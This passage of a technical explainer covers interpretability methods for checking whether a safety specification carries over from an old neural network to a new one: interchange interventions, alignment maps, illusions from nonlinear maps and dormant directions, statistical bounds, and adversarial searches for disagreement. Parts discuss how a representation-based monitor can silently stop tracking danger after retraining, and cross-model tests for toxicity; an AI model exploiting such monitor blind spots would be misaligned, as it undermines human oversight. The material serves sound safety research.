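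Grant also considers cases in which researchers can record a network's activations but can't change them. The intended use is comparison with brains, but engineers would face the same problem if they had only a log of the old network's activations. Grant's method searches the recorded activations for a representation that already has the concept value a swap should produce, and trains the maps to produce something close to it. This worked better than either kind of stitching in the direction that training couldn't test. However, Grant decided when to stop training by looking at the results in that direction, which engineers with only a log couldn't do.

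### Swaps between language models

The largest models in Grant's paper are versions of the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Grant fine-tuned three copies on toxic text and three on non-toxic text, then trained swaps between pairs of them. The receiving model had to continue with the words the donor model had generated. Swaps between two toxic models succeeded more often than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic one. Grant suggests detecting misalignment by comparing new models with known toxic and non-toxic ones.

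This is not yet a working test. For the non-toxic models, scores did not differ significantly between swaps with each other and swaps with the toxic models. All six models came from the same original model, so their coordinates were already similar. The score was the share of individual words predicted correctly, which is more lenient than the all-or-nothing score in the counting task. The swaps also moved everything relevant to the next words, so they didn't isolate the concept of toxicity.

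Several groups in 2026 made swaps between a model and its fine-tuned version. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a common form, in which both models receive the same input and activations from the specialised model replace those of the base model. Because the input is shared, this test shows where the two models differ, whereas an interchange intervention tests whether the swap transfers a concept's value.

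*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) moved eight directions per layer from an original model into a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The training had raised accuracy from 18.9% to 41.1%, and the swap lowered it to 24.4%, removing three-quarters of the gain. Average response length fell from 7,000 tokens to 4,200, compared with 2,700 for the original model. A few directions can evidently account for most of a difference in behaviour, at least between models that share an origin.

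*Represented but misread* (2026) found that such hybrids can also behave unlike either original network. In one experiment, moving activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model changed the measured response by more than the difference between the two models' responses. A change in output is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers predicted that change.

Swaps between models trained separately have been less successful. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. The mapped vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the larger model's own, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. But when the mapped vectors replaced the larger model's activations, it almost stopped answering correctly:

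| Activations in the larger model | Correct answers out of 396 (average over runs) |
|---|---|
| Its own, unchanged | 35 |
| Its own, passed through the replacement code | 35 |
| Mapped from the smaller model | 1 |
| Mapped, then rescaled to the normal length | 3 |
| Random vectors of the normal length | 0 |

The second row shows that the replacement code wasn't the problem. The mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length hardly helped. Zhang and Xin conclude that useful transfer probably requires training the map on its effects in the receiving model, as Grant's method does.

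The larger model was already poor at the task, and the result may reflect this particular map more than the two models. Chen and colleagues had joined a different pair of Pythia models with much less damage. A cosine similarity of 0.97 may also be weaker evidence than it appears. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that one early position can dominate an average over a text so much that almost any two words appear identical.

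Cárdenas Piepereit trained small nonlinear maps between models from different companies. Given a question, the map found the matching representation in the receiving model 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the mapped representation into the receiving model and checked whether the text it generated was closest to the right question out of 20. This worked in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, and in none when the inserted representation came from the wrong question. It never worked for the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the receiver, although their maps had matched representations just as well. The 30 trials used only ten questions, so the positive result is tentative.

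Both of these experiments replaced a whole representation, which is a harder test than swapping one concept and leaving the rest alone. Two others came closer to swapping single concepts, but in simpler settings. Zaghw and colleagues used synthetic data and carried edits between autoencoders, changing one concept at a time. *Med-SegLens* (2026) swapped individual features between sparse autoencoders trained on adult and paediatric medical images. Swapping shared features preserved the location and structure of what they responded to, while swapping the others gave diffuse responses or none.

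### A swap with the two alarms

The plant's engineers could use a swap to check whether the distinction between dangerous and harmless alarms carries over from the new network to the old one. The specification has to work on the new network's representations, so the new network is the donor and the old one processes the base input.

In the old network's two coordinates, a harmless alarm is (1, 0) and a dangerous one (1, 1). Suppose the new network represents the same information in rotated form, with harmless alarms at (0.6, 0.8) and dangerous ones at (−0.2, 1.4). The rotation that recovers the two coordinates is

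Q_new = (0.6 0.8; −0.8 0.6).

Q_old is the identity matrix, since the old coordinates are already separate, and D selects the second coordinate in both networks.

The engineers run the old network on a harmless alarm and the new network on a dangerous one. Q_new turns (−0.2, 1.4) into (1, 1). The engineers replace the second value in the old network's (1, 0) with the second value from Q_new's output, and the old network continues from (1, 1). If the old network's head labels all three states of the plant, it should now answer "dangerous", and the plant should shut down under the specification.

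Now suppose the new network maps both alarms to (0.6, 0.8), losing the distinction between them. The rotation maps the dangerous alarm to (1, 0), so the swap changes nothing. The head still outputs "harmless" and the plant keeps running.

The engineers also need to run the opposite swap, with a dangerous alarm in the old network and a harmless one in the new network. In the table's third possibility, the new network separates the alarms, but the swap replaces a coordinate that the old network doesn't use for danger.

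| Base alarm (old network) | Donor alarm (new network) | Distinction survives | New network merges the alarms | Swap replaces the wrong coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Dangerous | Dangerous | Harmless | Harmless |
| Dangerous | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Dangerous |

A new network that merges the alarms passes the second test because the predicted answer is the only one it can produce, so the engineers should report the two directions separately. Together, the two tests also help to locate the fault. The output follows the donor if the distinction survives, follows the base if the swap misses, and never changes if the new network has merged the alarms.

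If the old head only detects whether any alarm is sounding, it outputs "alarm" in every case, and IIA computed from its outputs would be perfect even after a collapse. The engineers would instead have to use the specification's output, the decision to shut down or keep running.

### Choosing the pairs

The people running the test choose which inputs to pair, so they can test a rare distinction as often as a common one. If the engineers drew both alarms in each pair at random from the plant's 10 dangerous and 100 harmless ones, the donor would be harmless ten times out of eleven, and a new network that merged the two kinds of alarm would have an IIA of 91%. Its IIA would be 50% if half the donors were dangerous, and zero if all of them were.

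Ten dangerous alarms and 100 harmless ones can be paired in 1,000 ways, but these aren't 1,000 independent tests, because every pair includes one of the same ten dangerous alarms. The engineers also have to hold out some of the ten when they train the rotations, or they will be testing the maps on cases used to fit them.

Two papers on swaps within one model show how to organise the pairs so that failures are visible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divided its examples into frequency bands and swapped activations between every pair of bands. For models with at least 160 million parameters, IIA was 0.94 or higher in all 20 combinations, so the average did not hide a band with poor results. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) swapped every pair of sampled inputs in both directions and drew a link between two inputs only if both swaps worked. If the new network merged the plant's alarms,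 a similar diagram of swaps between the two networks would show every dangerous alarm with no links.

A swap score between networks also needs something to compare it with. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which studies transfer between different types of content within a model, rescales each result as

(transfer score − random score) / (within-type score − random score).

The random score comes from swapping randomly chosen directions, and the within-type score comes from swaps within one type, which involve no transfer. A value of 0 means the transfer did no better than random directions, and 1 means it worked as well as a swap within one type. In the paper, the minimum for claiming a common mechanism was set in advance at 0.7.

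For the plant, swaps within the old network could supply the upper limit. If those succeed 96% of the time, swaps along random directions 4%, and swaps from the new network 50%, the result is (50 − 4) / (96 − 4) = 0.5, so half of the effect is lost in the transfer between networks. Swapping the whole representation is another useful comparison, since *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that a trained swap of a few directions can have a larger effect than replacing everything.

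## Where interchange interventions give false assurance

A trained swap can produce the predicted output even if the network doesn't normally use the concept in the way the researchers suppose. One cause is the *alignment map*, the invertible function that re-expresses a representation so that each concept has its own coordinates. In the swaps between networks described so far, this map was usually a rotation, sometimes with a change of scale. But the definition of a successful swap also allows more flexible maps, which can themselves perform the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

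### Alignment maps that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers put no limit on the alignment map, they can match any network to any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- Different inputs have different representations at every layer.
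- At every layer, each possible output has some representation that leads to it.
- The network has enough room to give each step of the algorithm its own place, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, there is always an alignment map with 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), meaning that every swap between real inputs gives the output the algorithm predicts.

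The idea behind the proof is easiest to follow with one concept at one layer. Let h(x) be the representation of input x.

1. Since every input has its own representation, the map can identify x from h(x). Let it turn h(x) into two groups of coordinates: v(x), the value that the algorithm gives the concept, and r(x), a code that identifies the input.
2. A swap combines the base's r with the donor's v. If the base and donor have the same concept value, the combination is just the base's own coordinates. The network gives its ordinary answer, which is correct because the network solves the task.
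3. If the values differ, no real input has that combination of coordinates. The map can therefore assign the combination to any unused representation, including one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.
4. There are only countably many combinations. A small change to a suitable representation usually leaves the output the same, so there are enough suitable representations for each combination to have its own, and the map stays invertible.

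In step 3, the map in effect looks up the right answer, and the network only outputs it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't show that training would find such a map.

Suppose the new network in the plant represents harmless alarms as (0.6, 0.8) and dangerous ones as (0.6, 0.8001). For practical purposes, it has merged them. The rotation from the earlier example gives the danger coordinate a value of 0.00006 instead of 1, so a swap hardly affects the old network. But a nonlinear map could stretch that gap to 1, and the swap would then work perfectly. The swap would fail under every map only if the new network represented both kinds of alarm identically, which would violate the second assumption.

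Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, starting with a task Geiger and colleagues had used, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. With linear maps, swapping the two intermediate results worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with nonlinear maps it worked almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex map they tried reached an IIA of over 80% in untrained networks with random weights.

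The hypothesis that the network stores the first object's identity still failed, as it had with a rotation, staying near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small, since the representation does seem to contain the identity. A hypothesis can therefore still fail with a nonlinear map of limited size, but the map's size may be the reason.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then uses it to pick the name. With a nonlinear map, IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. It was lower in the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover networks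 that can't do the task, but false matches can still occur in them, as they did in the randomly initialised models.

Sutter and colleagues computed these scores on held-out examples, so an ordinary test set wouldn't have exposed the problem. But the maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, apparently because they had learned something about the particular names. A held-out set is a better check if it also changes details that shouldn't matter to the concept. For example, the plant's engineers could hold out every reading from some incidents and sensors, rather than a random selection of readings.

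### Limiting the map

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses only linear maps because success with a nonlinear map is weaker evidence. Grant's maps between networks also avoid this problem.

The results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model support restricting the method to linear maps. The model began to learn the naming task at about training step 3,000. With the largest nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was nearly perfect throughout training, including before the first step. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did and approached 100% only at the end. Only the linear result therefore depends on what the model has learned.

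But using a linear map assumes that the network encodes the concept linearly. Several studies cited by Sutter and colleagues found concepts that networks encode nonlinearly, and a linear test could miss such concepts. Linear maps also sometimes achieved a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map when there is reason to believe the concept is linearly encoded, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

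Researchers can show that trade-off by reporting IIA for maps of increasing complexity. They had a similar argument about probes, because a complex probe can memorise the answers instead of finding information the network uses. That argument led to several partial remedies, but there is still no agreed limit on the complexity of probes or alignment maps.

A comparison with an untrained network is useful even without such a limit. If a map reaches 99% on the trained network and 98% on one with random weights, almost all of the score comes from the map and the structure of the inputs. If the scores are 99% and 55%, training has evidently changed something the swap depends on.

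### Swaps that use dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows another way linear maps can mislead. A swap can produce the predicted change in a network's output by activating a "dormant parallel pathway". The swap takes its information from a direction that doesn't affect the output and changes the output through another direction that is normally inactive.

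Suppose a plant network has three coordinates. The first, t, is 1 during a dangerous alarm and 0 during a harmless one. The second, u, has the same values, but the later layers don't use it. The third, d, is 0 on all real readings. The task head outputs "dangerous" if t + 2d is greater than 0.5, so its decision on real readings depends only on t.

Now the researchers swap along the direction halfway between u and d. A dangerous donor differs from a harmless base by (1, 0) in (u, d) coordinates, and the part of that difference along the chosen direction is (0.5, 0.5). The swap gives the base t = 0, u = 0.5 and d = 0.5, so t + 2d = 1 and the head outputs "dangerous". In the opposite swap, the base ends up with t = 1, u = 0.5 and d = −0.5, so t + 2d = 0 and the head outputs "harmless".

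Both swaps give the predicted answer, yet neither changes t. Swapping u or d alone wouldn't change the output, because the head doesn't use u and d is 0 in both inputs. Training searches for any direction that produces the predicted outputs, so it could find this one. Grant's requirement that swaps work inside the new network as well as between networks wouldn't exclude it, because the swaps above are within one network.

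Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers who use swaps of this kind need further evidence that they have found the direction the network normally uses. The paper doesn't conclude that such swaps are useless.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this notion of an illusion is too broad because it includes some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their swaps. They also argue that the explanations remain useful for predicting and controlling the network.

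That last argument is reasonable if the goal is control, because intervening on the mixed direction in the example will make the network answer "dangerous". The argument is weaker if the engineers want to know where the network represents danger so that they can attach a specification there. Since d never changes, a monitor on the mixed direction would depend on u. The monitor would work as long as u tracked danger, but further training could change u so that it no longer did, without affecting the network's answers or the task loss.

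### When unnatural states matter

If a coordinate has the same value on every real input, an interchange intervention can change it only by creating a representation that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) find in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often create such representations.

Swapping coordinates between two natural representations can produce one that lies outside the natural set. Suppose that the natural representations of one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point √2 × r from the centre, outside the disc. With enough swaps, this happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. Grant and colleagues also examined three common kinds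 of intervention on real models, including swaps with a learned rotation. In each, the altered representations differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other.

A departure from natural representations is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the representation h by a matrix W, and the swap adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's result doesn't change. The departure can also be harmless if later layers use only part of a coordinate's information. For example, if they depend only on whether a coordinate is positive, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect, even if 5 never occurs with the other coordinates' values.

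Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim. A change may alter the steps inside a block of layers without changing the block's output. Such a change wouldn't undermine a claim about the output, but it could undermine a claim about how the block computes it.

Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case, a circuit with three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the circuit classifies an input as A if the outputs sum to more than zero. Real A inputs activate either the first unit or the second, and real B inputs activate none. The researchers add the average difference between A and B to the representations of two B inputs. The circuit now classifies both as A, as predicted. But for one of these inputs, the only active unit is the third, which no real input in the example activates.

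The altered state may also behave as intended in one context but not in another. In an extension of the example, a separate signal represents the context. When the signal is below 0.75, the altered state still gives "A". Between 0.75 and 1, it gives a third answer, "C", which natural representations never produce at that signal level. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying several and reporting how far the altered representations are from natural ones, not counting differences that later layers ignore.

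They also propose a way to reduce the distance, which builds on Grant's earlier method for networks whose activations can be recorded but not changed. Let h_nat be the average of natural representations that already have the concept values a swap should produce, and h′ the swapped representation. The training loss becomes

L = L_swap + ε × ½[‖h′ − h_nat‖² − cos(h′, h_nat)],

where L_swap is the usual penalty for wrong outputs, cos is the cosine similarity and ε sets the weight of the new term.

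In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε brought the swapped representations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. The researchers then tested a version that applies the new term only to the concept's own coordinates and leaves out L_swap. On synthetic data with ten classes, it reduced the distance between the swapped and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. The original maps already had an almost perfect IIA, so one could not tell from the score that their swapped representations were further from natural ones.

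Distance from natural representations during training did matter when the researchers trained a map on one group of classes and tested it on another. The maps trained with the new loss had higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the unfamiliar group. Across the runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. The new term also penalises harmless departures, and they tested the version for the concept's coordinates only on synthetic data. In addition, h_nat is an average of natural representations, and such an average needn't be natural. In their three-unit circuit, the average of the two A representations activates no unit, so the circuit wouldn't classify it as A.

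### Different explanations with the same score

Even if the map is simple and all the swapped representations look natural, a perfect IIA may still fit several incompatible explanations. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA compares only outputs. It uses the answer the algorithm predicts after a swap, but not the steps the algorithm took to reach it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One possible algorithm checks whether at least one input is true, then excludes the case in which both are. Another checks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The two algorithms always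 give the same answer but use different intermediate results.

The researchers tested two candidate algorithms against every group of neurons. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm's intermediate results to the network with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. The search used groups of whole neurons, so a flexible rotation or nonlinear map didn't cause these matches.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of matches, but only up to about four functions. This suggests that a network with many tasks has less spare capacity in which to find alternative explanations.

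Exclusive or has only four combinations of true and false inputs, so there are few different swaps for telling one algorithm from another. Tasks with richer inputs allow more demanding tests. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might not have the same problem, but argue that anyone who believes they don't should explain why.

One response is to choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different algorithm for having one more step. They also consider stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. Finally, they consider whether uniqueness matters at all. If two explanations both predict the network's behaviour and help people control it, there may be no practical need to choose between them.

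The choice between explanations matters for a carried specification if they would give it different values. Suppose that all the dangerous alarms in the plant's test data came from sensors in one building, and all the harmless ones from another. Swaps of "danger" and swaps of "building" then predict the same outputs, so both concepts can have an IIA of 100%. If the network has encoded the building, the carried specification will miss a dangerous alarm from the building where all the test alarms were harmless.

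This case is easier to resolve than the exclusive-or case, where both algorithms agree on every input. A few dangerous alarms from the second building would distinguish the two concepts, if the engineers think to look for them.

### Finding the inputs on which swaps fail

IIA is also an average, so it has the same weakness as average stitching loss. An IIA of 80% could mean that interventions fail occasionally on every kind of input, or that they fail every time on one kind.

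*Bucketing the Good Apples* separates these possibilities. The method links two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then searches for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links are present. It then trains a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group. Researchers can use the result to describe where their hypothesis holds.

In one experiment, a small language model learned to evaluate "(A and B) or C". Interchange interventions that treated an early location as holding the final answer had an accuracy of about 78%. The inputs between which these swaps worked well were mainly those for which "A and B" was false, so the final answer was the same as C. The location therefore seemed to hold C rather than the answer. The average accuracy alone would have suggested a fairly good but noisy representation of the answer.

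Another experiment tested how a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model retrieves a fact from a list. The prompt describes ten people and what each one did, then asks about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model keeps track of the position of the relevant entry. Only 24% of pairs could be swapped in both directions. The hypothesis held for the first three entries and the last, but not for the six in between. Among inputs that a classifier chose using the model's internal features, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 98%.

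The third experiment was a search for a part of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that represents a city's language separately from its country and other attributes. The trained swap had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 14.3% on held-out data. Dense groups of English-speaking cities and of Spanish-speaking cities each had an IIA of about 98%, while swaps mostly failed in the remainder.

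The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the base and donor cities are both English-speaking, the answer stays "English" whether the swap succeeds or does nothing. The paper concludes that the training had isolated the language attribute only by collapsing most of the information about it. A high score within a group is therefore good evidence only if the group includes different values of the concept, as the group of list positions did.

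The experiments all began with an imperfect IIA, and the method may be less useful when the average IIA is already high. If 1% of inputs fail every swap, 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of pairs still work, which is enough for the method to put all the inputs in one group. The plant's engineers would do better to check the links for dangerous alarms directly than to rely on the algorithm to separate those alarms. The method also uses only inputs that the network answers correctly, so it omits cases where the network has already misjudged danger.

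### How certain an average is

Even as an average, IIA is only an estimate from a sample of swaps. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee treats it as the answer to a survey question: if someone drew inputs and interventions from a stated population, how often would the prediction be correct? If the researchers fix the number n of independent tests in advance, the true rate differs from the measured one by at most

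√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, this requires about 740 swaps. A margin of one point requires about 18,400.

This guarantee fails if the researchers keep checking the score and stop testing when they like it. Asiaee replaces the single interval with a sequence of intervals that are all valid at once, so the researchers can check as often as they want. In a more efficient version, the intervals narrow faster when the results vary little, and in the experiments this version usually needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests. If the researchers compare 20 layers and report the best, a simple correction is to divide the permitted error δ by 20.

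The population from which interventions are drawn can matter more than the margin of error. Asiaee simplified a handwritten-digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, then compared the simplified and original networks' answers after making matching swaps in both. The table shows how often the two networks agreed when each retained neuron had a 10% or a 50% chance of being swapped.

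| How the network was simplified | 10% chance of swapping | 50% chance of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing removed neurons with linear estimates | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Removing the neurons that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Removing neurons at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With the milder swaps, the second method needed only 64 tests to establish that agreement was above 90%. With the stronger swaps, none of the simplified networks passed that threshold. The networks were the same in both cases, so "99% agreement" means little unless the researchers also describe the swaps.

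Asiaee's method also lets researchers test suspected failures more often. They draw some interventions from the stated population and others from a distribution that favours likely failures, then give less weight to the oversampled cases. In the digit experiments, this sampling was more useful for finding failures than for establishing a high score. For the best of the simplified networks, it raised the number of tests needed from 64 to 131.

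The weights make the final score an estimate for the original population, so a rare failure has little effect on the score even after the search has found it. If dangerous donors make up 1% of the swaps and always fail, IIA can still be 99%, with a very narrow interval. To measure these failures separately, the engineers would have to define a second population that contains only swaps with dangerous donors.

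Asiaee states that a precise estimate doesn't show that the explanation is right. In GPT-2, a set of three attention heads restored 96.4% of the behaviour under study, and a set of thirteen restored 97.2%. Both sets passed a 95% threshold, even though they imply different explanations of which parts of the model produce the behaviour.

### What has to accompany a high score

A high IIA supports the claim that a concept has kept its role in the new network if the following conditions also hold:

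1. *The map is the one that will carry the specification.* A successful swap through a rotation is no evidence about a separately trained stitching map. The same training procedure should also score much lower on a network with random weights.
2. *The swapped representations resemble natural ones.* Where they differ, the difference should lie in directions that the later layers ignore, and the swaps should work in more than one context.
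3. *The test includes cases on which rival concepts disagree.* For danger and building, this means dangerous and harmless alarms from both buildings.
4. *The goal-relevant distinction has its own score.* That score should come from swaps that ought to change the specification's output, in each direction separately, with an interval based on the number of distinct cases.

The first two conditions are matters of degree, because there is no agreed limit on how complex a map can be or how far a representation can be from natural ones. The third can cover only the rivals that somebody has thought of. If the score is high but one of the conditions fails, the engineers know that they can control the network's output in the tested cases, but they still don't know whether the specification will read the right concept.

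## Tests off the training distribution and under adversarial search

Engineers can also test a carried specification without a list of rival concepts. They can look for inputs on which the old specification and the carried one give different values, then work out why.

Let A be the set of inputs on which the specification has to work. The aim is to find the x in A with the largest

gap(x) = |U(h_old(x)) − U(T(h_new(x)))|.

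The first term is the specification's value on the old network, and the second is the carried specification's value on the new one. Nobody has to label x, because the new value is compared with the old one. But the old network must still run, and both networks must be able to process the same x. If the new network has different sensors, the engineers have to simulate states of the plant and generate both sets of readings from each state.

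The engineers can choose the inputs themselves, such as readings from a cold winter if all the training data came from summer. They can have an algorithm search A for the largest gap. Or they can let a system choose its actions using the carried specification and observe the results.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

A standard test set doesn't show how a network will behave on chosen shifts like the winter readings. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data. This is a problem if those networks behave differently on other data, because the procedure picks among them arbitrarily.

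They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned BiT, a larger pretrained model, 30 times. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
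| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s differed from one another in accuracy about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor guide to its accuracy on the altered ones. Pairs of ResNet-50s disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images, though part of that increase is because they made more mistakes on ObjectNet.

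The same thing happened with networks that grade photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten of them, then tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Two of the networks were calibrated almost identically on the four familiar camera types but clearly differently on the fifth. If a clinic referred patients using a fixed threshold, the choice between these two networks could change who was referred, and the usual test set would not reveal this difference beforehand.

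With underspecification, networks trained on the same data differ from one another. In one of the language experiments, 100 fine-tuned models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 at judging how similar two sentences are, but the correlation between a model's judgements about professions and the share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. When a shortcut really is the best predictor in the training data, by contrast, every network should pick it up, so retraining from another seed wouldn't help.

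Researchers have since run similar stress tests on models for medical imaging, language inference and clinical prediction, as *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) notes.

Stitching maps can be underspecified too, like the map whose row 7 could contain any numbers. Engineers can check for this by training T from several starting points and comparing the carried scores on unfamiliar readings. If the scores differ, the training data didn't determine the answer there. This check doesn't require the old network, but it can't find an error that all the maps share. A map fitted by least squares also usually comes out the same every time, so the engineers would have to vary the readings they fit it to.

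### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe used as a specification may also fail on unfamiliar data before it is transferred to another network. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The probe's directions partly separated correct from incorrect answers on the data it was trained on. The separation weakened when the test dataset was left out of the training data, and largely collapsed when the probe was trained on a different task. A new probe trained on each dataset still worked well, so the information was still present but its relation to the representation had changed.

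That is a problem for a carried specification, because it keeps its old weights. The change can also be ordinary. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes have trouble with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Klindt, 2026) proposes three checks on what a successful probe has found, including performance on unfamiliar data. A probe can be accurate even if the representation curves in directions the probe doesn't measure, and this curvature matters when the data change. In six pretrained vision transformers, Klindt found more structure than in a random baseline, but much less than a linear model of the world would have.

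Some of these failures may be predictable. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares probes trained in different domains, using a similarity measure that accounts for how the data vary. In all eight conditions tested, that measure had a strong linear relation to how well a probe worked in another domain. The plain angle between the probes predicted this much less well.

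Another idea is to use only features that the network has been shown to rely on. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this by predicting whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would answer correctly. They first used Distributed Alignment Search on familiar inputs to locate a variable the model computes on the way to its answer. Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, then has three steps.

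1. Run the model on the unfamiliar input and record its value for the variable.
2. Copy that value into several familiar inputs that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Count how often the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. A high share suggests that the model's answer to the unfamiliar input is correct.

If the model has computed the variable, the value should also work in other inputs. The table compares this method with two ordinary probes for correctness. One reads the last token of the prompt, a common default, and the other reads the located variable. Each cell gives the AUROC on familiar inputs, then on changed ones.

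| Task and change | Probe on last token | Probe on located variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Which person is meant? Names from another language | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.91 → 0.81 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

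The last-token probe beats counterfactual simulation on familiar prices but falls far behind it on changed prices. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. They conclude that features with a causal role are more robust than others.

The table supports a narrower claim, that most of the advantage seems to come from copying the located variable's value into other inputs and checking that it works. Reading from the right place isn't enough, since a probe on the located variable also lost much of its accuracy. When Huang and colleagues reworded the prompts in the second task, that probe scored 0.67, while a probe on the other parts of the representation scored 0.75.

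Variables with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) predicted correctness better until IIA was close to 1, where the relation disappeared. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects yet predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

All these scores measure whether a model's answer is right, not whether a safety specification still applies. The plant's engineers could adapt the method to test this by copying the danger value from an unfamiliar winter reading into familiar readings and checking whether the specification's decision matches the copied value.

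### Searching for disagreement

Hand-picked distribution shifts cover only the changes that someone has thought of. A gradient search can find others, because it uses the networks' gradients to compute which change to the input would increase the gap.

With linear maps and probes, the difference between the two scores is

d(x) = h_old(x)w − h_new(x)Pw − bw.

The search starts from an ordinary input and repeatedly moves it a small distance in the direction that increases d fastest. If a step leaves A, the search moves to the nearest input in A. A second search decreases d. For the plant, the first search looks for dangers that the carried specification misses, and the second looks for needless shutdowns.

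Suppose the old specification responds to the pressure p in a vessel, and the carried one responds to the temperature t. Pressure and temperature are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and they were equal in every training reading, so the two specifications always agreed. A search that starts from (p, t) = (0.5, 0.5) and increases d = p − t raises the pressure and lowers the temperature by 0.1 at each step, reaching (1, 0) after five steps. The vessel is then cold and at full pressure, and the old specification would shut it down while the carried one would leave it running.

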